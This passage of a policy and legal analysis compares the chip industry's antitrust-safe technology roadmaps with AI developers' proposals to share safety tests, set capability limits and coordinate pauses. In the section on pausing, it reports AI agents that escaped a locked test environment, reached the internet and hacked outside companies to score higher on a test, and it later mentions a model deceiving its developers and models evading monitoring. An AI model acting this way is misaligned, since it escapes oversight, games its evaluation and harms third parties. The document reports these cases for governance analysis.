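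The government sponsored the next effort, a project called MicroTech 2000. It aimed to develop a manufacturing process with 0.12-micron features, fine enough to make a one-gigabit memory chip, by 2000, which was earlier than forecast at the time. In April 1991 nearly a hundred people from companies, universities and federal agencies met in North Carolina to consider the project. Their report set out how to advance the technology by roughly one generation. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it would be worth the cost. The federal committee behind the project then asked the SIA to take over the work.

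The SIA's technology committee, under Moore, held a three-day workshop in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. About 200 people attended, divided among eleven working groups on subjects such as lithography and materials. Each group had already circulated a draft and revised it in response to comments. The groups met separately and together to reach consensus and debated any points still in dispute in open session. The SIA published the results in 1993 and gave copies away worldwide. Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 update.

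The associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined in. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, the committee became international in 1997. It published the first *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS) in 1998 and fully revised it in odd-numbered years until 2013. Officials did some of the writing, and staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chaired three of the working groups for the 2013 edition.

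The MicroTech project's planners wanted the one-gigabit memory chip, with 0.12-micron features, by 2000, but the SIA's 1992 roadmap put both in 2004. A plaintiff could cite the later date as evidence of an agreement to slow down, since competitors had discussed whether it would pay to go faster before their association published the roadmap.

A lawsuit over the roadmap would probably have started here, but the innocent explanation is more convincing. MicroTech's date was for a special national effort, while the SIA's groups extended the industry's past rate of progress. Suppliers and officials attended the same meetings, and there is no sign that any company promised to wait. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts in 1994 doubted the industry could keep up its pace for another fifteen years, while the organizers assumed it would.

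### One row of the 1992 roadmap

The row for feature size, the width of the smallest details on a chip, gave these targets for the start of production:

| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (microns) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Later editions also color-coded the tables, marking a target red if nobody knew a workable way to meet it in manufacturing. A red 2007 entry of 0.10 microns, for example, would mean that the contributors expected the industry to need such chips in 2007 but did not know how to make them.

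The row commits no one to a target. It names no companies, so it cannot show that a particular firm has promised to reach 0.18 microns in 2001, much less that one has promised not to reach it in 2000. Companies face no penalty for missing the date and break no rule by beating it. A red cell would make little sense as a promise, because no company could be sure of keeping it.

Suppliers and researchers can still use the row to plan their work. A company that makes lithography machines can see that customers will want 0.18-micron patterns in 2001 and work back to the year it must have a prototype. An instrument maker can work toward measuring lines of that width by the same date. University researchers can look for the red cells and apply for money to work on them. JEITA's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmap Committee of Japan* similarly describes the committee's work as giving equipment makers,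 materials makers and universities a picture of future technology.

The industry often departed from its plans. At the 1987 lithography workshop, participants listed X-rays among the options for printing 0.35-micron features. They did not foresee that manufacturers would extend an existing ultraviolet method to that size, which the industry chose to do only in 1994. The change to wafers 300 millimeters across also did not go as planned. Moore said that the industry had to move in "lock step" because suppliers could not afford to develop two generations of machines. Suppliers then invested in 300-millimeter equipment before the chipmakers were ready to accept it, and some complained that SEMATECH had started too early. If the chipmakers had made a binding agreement on the date, they would not have left their suppliers waiting.

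An antitrust lawyer would worry more about the rows on cost. The 1992 table set a target for the cost of processing a wafer, falling from $4.00 per square centimeter in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007. The organizers also divided this cost among the steps of production, with 35 percent for lithography ($1.40 per square centimeter at the 1992 target), 25 percent for metal layers and etching, and smaller shares for the rest. The Act excludes exchanges of cost information unless a venture reasonably requires them.

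The chipmakers had a good defense because these targets were for the whole industry, not any company's actual costs or prices, and suppliers need to know what customers can afford as well as what they want to print. But a court would want to know whether companies had disclosed their own costs to one another to produce the groups' starting figure.

Choosing technologies together also hurt some suppliers. Garcia describes roadmapping as picking winners and losers among technologies, "not companies", but for a supplier with only one product, the two may be the same. Garcia also defines a roadmap as including a common path for research and development, which is closer to a joint plan than to a forecast. The roadmap's defense depended on each company staying free to buy whatever it liked. If chipmakers had agreed to refuse a supplier's machine because it did not fit the path, their position would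 have been like that of the steel companies in the plastic conduit case.

### Safeguards at the meetings

The industry used a few practices to keep discussions away from prices and products. Before the 1992 workshop, organizers sent an agenda and discussion guidelines, which Garcia reproduces, to the group on interconnect, the wiring between a chip's transistors. They invited suppliers, customers, universities and government as well as chipmakers. Chipmakers would have found it hard to agree secretly to hold back in front of the customers this would hurt, although they could always talk elsewhere.

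The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) states on its cover that it is for "technology assessment only" and disregards commercial considerations about individual products or equipment. The 2013 edition carries the same words. The disclaimer proves little by itself, since a cartel could print one too. It was more useful as an instruction to contributors, who could cite it when refusing to discuss a rival's product.

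Publishing the roadmap tables was a better safeguard because customers, outsiders and the Justice Department could read the same tables as the companies that wrote them. But companies can also coordinate through public statements, so publication worked only because the tables gave targets for the whole industry and left out individual companies' plans.

Trade bodies in the industry still use similar rules. Staff at SEMI, the association of equipment and materials suppliers, steer members away from improper topics. SEMI's *Antitrust Reminder* warns members not to test how far a discussion can go before someone stops it. The nonprofit Natcast ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a recent American research consortium. Its *NSTC Antitrust Policy* (2025) concedes that the consortium's meetings necessarily bring competitors together and that its rules cannot guarantee protection from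 liability. The World Semiconductor Council, where chip industry associations from several countries meet, recorded in its joint statement that antitrust counsel attended its meeting (WSC, 2026).

### Which bodies notified the government

Justice Department notices in the *Federal Register* show which chip industry bodies filed under the Act. The department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996) gives the date of SRC's filing. Department of Justice notices with the same title from 1999 and 2001 cover the suppliers' body and the international consortium. Department of Justice (2015) covers SEMATECH itself.

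| Body | First filing | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | January 7, 1985 | Companies paying for university research |
| SEMATECH | April 22, 1988 | American chipmakers, later foreign ones too |
| International 300MM Initiative, later International SEMATECH | August 15, 1996 | Chipmakers from the United States, Europe and Asia |
| SEMI/SEMATECH | October 7, 1998 | More than a hundred suppliers |
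| SIA roadmaps and the ITRS | None apparent | Companies, universities and government laboratories |

The Act gave existing ventures 90 days from its enactment to notify, and SRC filed on day 88. SEMATECH filed eight months after its incorporation, so it was on time only if its members signed their written agreement in late January 1988 or later. SEMATECH was still reporting membership changes in 2015.

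The international consortium used the Act for the change to 300-millimeter wafers, the work that came closest to a shared timetable. When it reported its new name in February 1998, its list of members included five foreign chipmakers, Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and TSMC. The government did not publish the notice of that filing until April 2001, but the delay should not have affected the members' limit on damages, which does not depend on prompt publication.

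The roadmap, by contrast, seems to have relied on ordinary antitrust law, the usual practices of trade associations and the open participation of government. None of these gave the companies immunity. Officials cannot exempt companies from antitrust law by attending their meetings, and if a court had found an illegal agreement behind the roadmap, the companies would have faced treble damages.

Filing may have been impractical because a notified venture has to keep reporting new members, and the roadmap had hundreds of contributors who changed from one edition to the next. Even SRC, which had a formal membership, reported six companies joining and six leaving in a single filing in December 1995.

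A chipmaker sued over the roadmap would still have had good arguments for the rule of reason. Courts might have applied it anyway to an open exchange of technical forecasts. The company could also have argued that the roadmap, as an exchange of research information, was a joint venture under the Act, which requires the rule of reason for joint ventures even without notification. SEMATECH's members could have argued further that the roadmap work SEMATECH helped organize fell within its own notification and so qualified for single damages. Companies outside SEMATECH that had helped write the same tables could not have made that argument.

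## The kinds of agreement AI developers have made or proposed

AI developers share technical information much as the chipmakers did, but several also want to arrange to slow development. Their arrangements and proposals differ in how much freedom each company gives up. In the loosest, companies warn one another about threats and keep full control of their own plans. They can go further by adopting common tests, or by each deciding for itself when to pause. Under a tighter arrangement, several companies would sign contracts with the same outside auditor, whose findings could stop all of them. Under the tightest, a formal pacing agreement, companies would promise one another directly to slow down or stop. By early December 2026, AI companies were doing some version of the first three, but no group had announced either of the last two.

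### Sharing information and running common tests

The main body for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A company that discovers a way to trick chatbots into explaining how to make a nerve agent, for example, could warn the others before anyone exploits it. Felstead notes that very few details about how the sharing works are public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much happens.

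Felstead also lists closer forms of technical cooperation. Developers could report accidents and near misses to one another, share computing power for safety work, or build models together only for testing. The last two would be much like SEMATECH, since the companies would pool resources for work that none of them sells.

Common tests take a little more coordination, because companies have to agree on what to measure. A Frontier Model Forum technical report describes one possible test, in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without an AI model's help. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers have published safety frameworks that list capabilities they would consider intolerably dangerous without adequate safeguards and explain how test results will affect their decisions. If every company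 ran the same test in the same way, the others could learn from a failure at one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on a small scale by running safety tests on each other's models.

### Pausing, alone or together

A company can also pause on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the episode had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

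Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. Public appeals for all companies to pause have not worked. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow.

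Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to solve this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead considers the most developed plan of its kind. A test result would trigger the pause, in five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
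4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers defined beforehand.

Suppose four developers take part, and a test shows that the first one's new model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a biological weapon. The first developer stops work on it, and the other three stop work on comparable models, even though theirs have not failed a test. Developers have an incentive to join because no rival can use the delay to overtake them. The weakness is that a company that reports a failure halts its own work, so it has a reason not to test very hard.

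Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, which differ in what happens if the second developer doesn't want to pause. In the voluntary version, it can carry on but would get some bad publicity. In another, each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. If the second developer carried on, it would be breaking its contract with the auditor, but not a direct promise to its rivals. This version also addresses the incentive to test lightly, since companies no longer test themselves. In a formal pausing agreement, the developers make promises to one another and can set consequences for breaking them. Alaga and Schuett also consider a version in which the law requires the tests and pauses, so companies would not need an agreement.

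### From the June call to the September essay

Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism in a June 4, 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. It said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends a pause and who decides disputes. This would be the tightest kind of formal agreement, but Anthropic named no trigger or partners. It planned to spend the following months organizing conversations with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

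On July 28, employees of several rival labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one later. The statement is good evidence that senior people at competing firms shared a worry, but it did not commit their employers to anything.

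Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for acting now because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because AI systems were helping to build the next ones, and because the OpenAI break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

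Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate. Third, democratic governments would seek arrangements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that companies would keep training models under pacing, but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

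Huamani reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement the same day. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also describes Altman's and Musk's replies as favorable. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. These replies later became the core of the subscribers' lawsuit, but none of the executives is reported to have named a limit, a date or a penalty.

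Less is public about direct talks between the companies. Altman told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. This shows some contact between companies over a shared text, but not that they negotiated over release schedules or training plans, and what they have said to one another in private is unknown.

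### What the companies have agreed since September

The companies' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). The commitments had no legal force at the time (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering whether to make them binding (Open Magazine, 2026).

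The Accord is one of the looser agreements, along with common standards. Each company promised to have its own work checked but did not promise to do less of it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where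 the redactions mattered.

This arrangement is useful for a company worried about antitrust law, because it shows sensitive material to the evaluator but not to competitors. But it is a poor basis for a mutual pause, since a rival deciding whether to stop would have to rely on METR's account of what Anthropic was doing. METR reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. An embedded evaluator also has less power than the auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, who could order every participant to stop.

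In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. This is in tension with Anthropic's June essay, in which the company expected to join a verified temporary pause. The two positions may be closer than they look, because the pause in the June essay depended on labs in several countries stopping together. Even so, slower development is the aim and a full stop is a remote possibility.

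### Measuring how far a model has advanced

Companies cannot promise to hold back at a certain level of capability unless they agree on how to recognize it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

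To find the loss, researchers take text the model has not seen and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power L, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A lower loss is better. At a loss of 0.90, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and at 0.70, about 50 percent.

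Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so this one number can track general progress even when AI systems do much of the development work. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. Altman hoped the field would agree to such limits, and linked the idea to the standards companies had promised to develop under the Accord.

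Pachocki backed the proposal with OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 to 0.70 would take nine years at the first rate and sixteen months at the second. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text.

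Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Figures from Kaplan's article, as given in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this leaves out:

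| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored twelve points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also objects that, under a limit, companies could shift a model's perplexity score by changing how they train it or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes a similar point. Someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would score badly on any text containing one. Kaplan also expects companies held back on pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and thinks this could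 be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and would include one in a wider set of controls.

Anthropic's alternative is to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. This builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

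A set of measures is harder to game than a single number, and it would have caught the jump from GPT-4o to o3, but it sets a less clear limit. If a model is over the limit on one measure and under it on another, someone has to decide which counts, and each company will be tempted to favor the measure on which it has the most room left. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies spend on improving models, which avoids measuring the models themselves. This requires sorting a company's work into capabilities research and everything else, and they would count doubtful cases as capabilities research.

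### A limit compared with a roadmap target

Chipmakers could agree on a measure more easily because a micron is the same length in every factory, whereas a model's loss per token depends on how its developer splits up text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its loss per token comes out lower. If two models have a total loss of 100 on the same page, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token will be 1.0 and 0.77. Each company has also measured itself on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only how quickly the two companies' loss curves fall. Scoring every model on the same hidden text and dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem, but a neutral body would have to hold the text.

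With a common scale, Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would look much like a roadmap entry, since it is a forecast of where the technology will change. But chipmakers were free to beat the roadmap's dates, whereas a limit has an effect only if companies that could exceed it choose not to.

The red cells in the chip roadmap showed researchers which problems they had to solve for the industry to keep advancing. Pachocki instead wants developers to stop at the limit until somebody has solved a different problem, such as finding a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

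OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures about their own companies, whereas the roadmap gave industry-wide figures. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but he thought it worth doing anyway. Like the roadmap's figures, they are at least public, a safeguard that data passed privately between companies would lack.

It also matters how companies adopt a limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which each lab would adopt the limits individually, while Pachocki wrote of an industry standard to which developers are committed. A company that announces it will stop at 0.70 whatever its rivals do is pausing unilaterally. If it promises to stop only if the others promise the same, it is making a pacing agreement, even at the same limit.

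A pacing agreement would also need inspectors, which the roadmap never needed. An AI developer that secretly trained past a limit would gain a lead over every company that complied, and only the developer can see the measured loss of its unreleased model.

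## The view that existing law already allows safety cooperation

Most of what AI developers now do together leaves each free to decide what to build and when to sell it. Many antitrust lawyers think existing law allows this kind of cooperation, and that developers need at most a clearer statement from the enforcement agencies. Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, identifies four existing paths to joint safety work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

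### Why joint safety work should pass

Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a market. Two developers who run the same biology test on their models have not raised a price or delayed a product, so a plaintiff would struggle at that step. The developers could also claim benefits that courts count, since sharing the cost of a test saves money and business customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or obey a hacker. They would not need a court to count the protection of people who never bought the product.

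Abbott (2026) made this case to the agencies in April in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Abbott was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021 and now works at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center. He argued that developers ordinarily help competition when they agree on testing methods, categories for reporting incidents, or protocols for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). Such work reduces uncertainty for customers and for companies that build on the models. In his view, the protections that Congress gave joint ventures and standards bodies "map naturally onto AI".

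Abbott would not protect companies that make naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers, shut out rivals without a technical reason, or exchange sensitive information that the project does not need. A pacing agreement looks like an agreement on output, so it probably would not be protected even under this favorable reading of the law.

Standards bodies offer developers an established way to agree on tests. An open committee could publish a method for measuring how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, and describe the safeguards a risky model needs. Each company would then decide whether to follow the standard. A standard for testing models is easier to defend than one that limits their capabilities, because a limit restricts the product itself.

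Altman took a similar position on September 14, two days after Amodei asked for a waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that Altman saw no reason to wait for Congress to pass a law or grant an exemption. He said OpenAI was already writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. OpenAI can do that alone, so section 1 does not apply. He also wanted shared industry standards for monitoring and safety, which require agreement but are the kind of work Abbott had in mind. Altman was probably right that both could proceed without a new law or exemption, but neither involves rivals agreeing to slow down.

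### The Chamber of Commerce panel

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat a harder case, in which rival AI developers decide together to delay or coordinate their releases for safety reasons. The panel includes former senior officials from both enforcement agencies, and the answers are anonymous. Panelists could say that existing principles were enough, or that the firms needed an exemption or guidance.

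Most panelists opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. A typical answer was that the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation, and that prompt replies from the agencies would reassure companies and set limits. Some panelists wanted no change. One of them accepted that fear of the law might deter some useful conduct, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". Among those whose answers were published, only one panelist was open to an exemption, and wanted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

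Panelists could oppose an exemption without thinking that companies may already agree to slow down together. One opposed it because, in their view, the developers had shown that they could not be trusted to make AI safe, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Both could oppose an exemption because they want a pacing agreement to stay illegal. The panel's answers are good evidence that experienced antitrust lawyers trust existing law to tell good cooperation from bad, but weaker evidence that a pacing agreement would count as good.

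One panelist disputed that courts could weigh safety at all. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. The panelist feared that if agencies let safety excuse a loss of competition, other social goals would be used as excuses too. This objection is a serious problem for a pacing agreement, but it matters much less for joint testing, where the developers do not need to excuse any loss of competition.

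### Agency guidance since 2000

Until December 2024, companies had the kind of guidance most of the panel wanted. The agencies' 2000 guidelines covered joint research, production and marketing, information sharing and some trade association work, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025). Under the guidelines' safe harbours, the agencies presumed a collaboration was lawful if it and its members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that this presumption never applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

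A separate safe harbour for research applied if at least three other independent groups had the resources and incentive to do similar work. Joint testing by OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified, with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI as the three others. The safe harbour would not have covered joint testing by all five companies.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, a month after the presidential election, with the FTC commissioners voting 3 to 2 in favour. In a joint statement, the agencies said that the courts had since decided many relevant cases, that the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, and that they risked creating safe harbours with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". They advised businesses to read the statutes and the case law. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak complained that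 this left businesses "grasping in the dark".

ICLE replies that the safe harbours only described which cases the agencies were unlikely to bring, without granting immunity, and that an agency can do this without a special statute. This seems right, but it also means the safe harbours could do little for a company facing a private lawsuit.

The agencies kept their separate cybersecurity policy, under which "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". AI developers can already use this policy. If one developer warns the others that hackers can hijack its AI agents, the warning fits the policy well. A report that a model deceived its own developers during training fits less clearly, because no outside attacker is involved.

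Under new leadership, the agencies asked the public on February 23, 2026 what new guidelines should cover, including how to treat information and data sharing. Andrew Ferguson, who now chaired the FTC and had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, said the withdrawal was done "entirely out of spite and resentment". The FTC later announced that the agencies had extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21. In Lawfare, Felstead suggested that new guidance could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In July several experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel asked for the return of safe harbours.

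Companies still could not count on lenient treatment. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest* reports that four days after opening the inquiry, the Justice Department told a court it does not presume an exchange of information to be lawful, even if the data are old, anonymous and combined. Abbott recommends using anonymous, combined data, which probably reduces the risk but does not guarantee that an exchange is lawful.

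The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines as of early December 2026. In September, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

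### Business review letters and advisory opinions

Developers can ask the Justice Department about a particular plan without waiting for new guidelines. The department revived its business review letters in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies describe conduct they have not yet begun, and the department may state its intentions, decline to answer or respond in some other way.

The department issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021. It received fewer than five requests a year for most of the 2010s, but issued nine letters in 2020 as companies sought clarity during the pandemic. It usually took three to six months to reply. In 2013 it considered a joint venture that would leave a Connecticut airport with a single provider of flight support services, and said it had "no present intention" of challenging it. A large market share therefore does not rule out a favorable reply,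 which matters to AI developers because a testing venture would be most useful if all the leading companies joined.

Six months is long enough in AI that a developer might replace a model before the department had finished considering it. But developers could ask about their procedure instead of a particular model, describing who runs the tests, who sees the results and what each company keeps to itself. A single letter could then cover several generations of models.

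The Justice Department's business review letters began as a "railroad release", a promise not to start criminal proceedings. The department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, according to *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, so it states only whether it intends to enforce the law against them. The FTC can give advisory opinions. Its commissioners may answer questions that are novel or important to the public, and joint testing of AI models would probably qualify. Its staff can answer other requests, but their advice does not bind the commissioners.

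Either agency can change its position. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a business review letter states the department's intention only as of the date of the letter. In August 2026 the department withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) reports that the withdrawal may signal future scrutiny of the advisory firm. Letters can still be useful, since this one lasted 39 years, but a company cannot treat one as permanent.

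### Two labs notify a testing venture

Unlike letters, the Act offers protection in suits by other plaintiffs. Suppose two AI developers sign a written agreement on January 12, 2027 to test whether each other's unreleased models can help a novice make a biological weapon or evade monitoring. The developers will exchange the results and work together on safeguards.

The two companies have until April 12 to notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture. They file on February 1, naming both companies and describing the venture's nature and objectives. They do not have to give their nationality, because the venture will not produce anything. One of the agencies must publish a notice by March 3, and the limit on damages starts no later than that date.

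The developers need to word the description carefully. "Promoting AI safety" would probably be too vague to qualify, while "testing for biological risks" would leave out the work on monitoring. A better description would mention both kinds of test, the exchange of results and the development of safeguards.

The Act would treat their activities as follows:

| What the two developers do | Position under the Act |
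|---|---|
| Run the same tests on both models | Covered, as experiments |
| Exchange results, flaws and fixes | Covered, as an exchange of research information |
| Bar staff from using the other company's secrets | Covered, if reasonably necessary to protect those secrets |
| Exchange prices, sales figures or marketing plans | Excluded, unless the venture reasonably requires it |
| Agree not to release a model that fails | Excluded, as an agreement about providing a product |
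| Agree to stop other training after a failure | Excluded, as a limit on a member's other research |

The covered activities would get the rule of reason and, because the developers filed, single damages. Ordinary antitrust law would govern the rest.

The developers would therefore be wise to test together but make their release decisions separately. Before the venture began, each could publish a policy on what it would do if a model failed. If both models then failed and both companies delayed their release, each could point to its own policy as an independent reason for the delay. A plaintiff would answer that each company shared its results knowing how the other would respond. That argument would be much stronger if an executive had written, "We'll hold ours if you hold yours."

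The companies could reduce this risk by hiring an outside tester who gives each company only its own results. But they would then learn less from each other's failures, which was much of the reason for working together.

At least one AI body, MLCommons, has already notified the government under the Act. The consortium, which includes large chip and AI companies, filed in September 2020. It is best known for benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models, but in December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Whether the damages limit covers AILuminate depends on how MLCommons described its objectives. The filing is a closer precedent for shared testing than for a venture in which rivals give each other access to their unreleased models.

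### Private plaintiffs and states

The main objection to relying on existing law is that agency guidance and letters do not bind private plaintiffs or states. The subscribers whose lawsuit Huamani reported in September needed no agency's permission to sue. A request for a business review letter could help such plaintiffs, because the Justice Department generally publishes the request along with its answer.

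Developers that run joint tests can reduce their legal risk in private and state suits as well as federal ones, because the Act binds courts in all of them. They can seek a letter for reassurance about the Justice Department and file a notification to limit what anyone else can win. A private plaintiff would also have to show that weakened competition caused it a loss. A subscriber would find it hard to prove that a joint biology test had made a chatbot worse or more expensive.

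The developers would still have to pay for their defense and would rarely recover the cost. Large AI companies can afford this, but a small nonprofit that runs the tests for them might not be able to, even if it would eventually win.

The reply does not work for a pacing agreement, because the Act's exclusions would leave the companies open to treble damages. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not reduce those damages.

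## The view that Congress or the agencies should grant a narrow waiver

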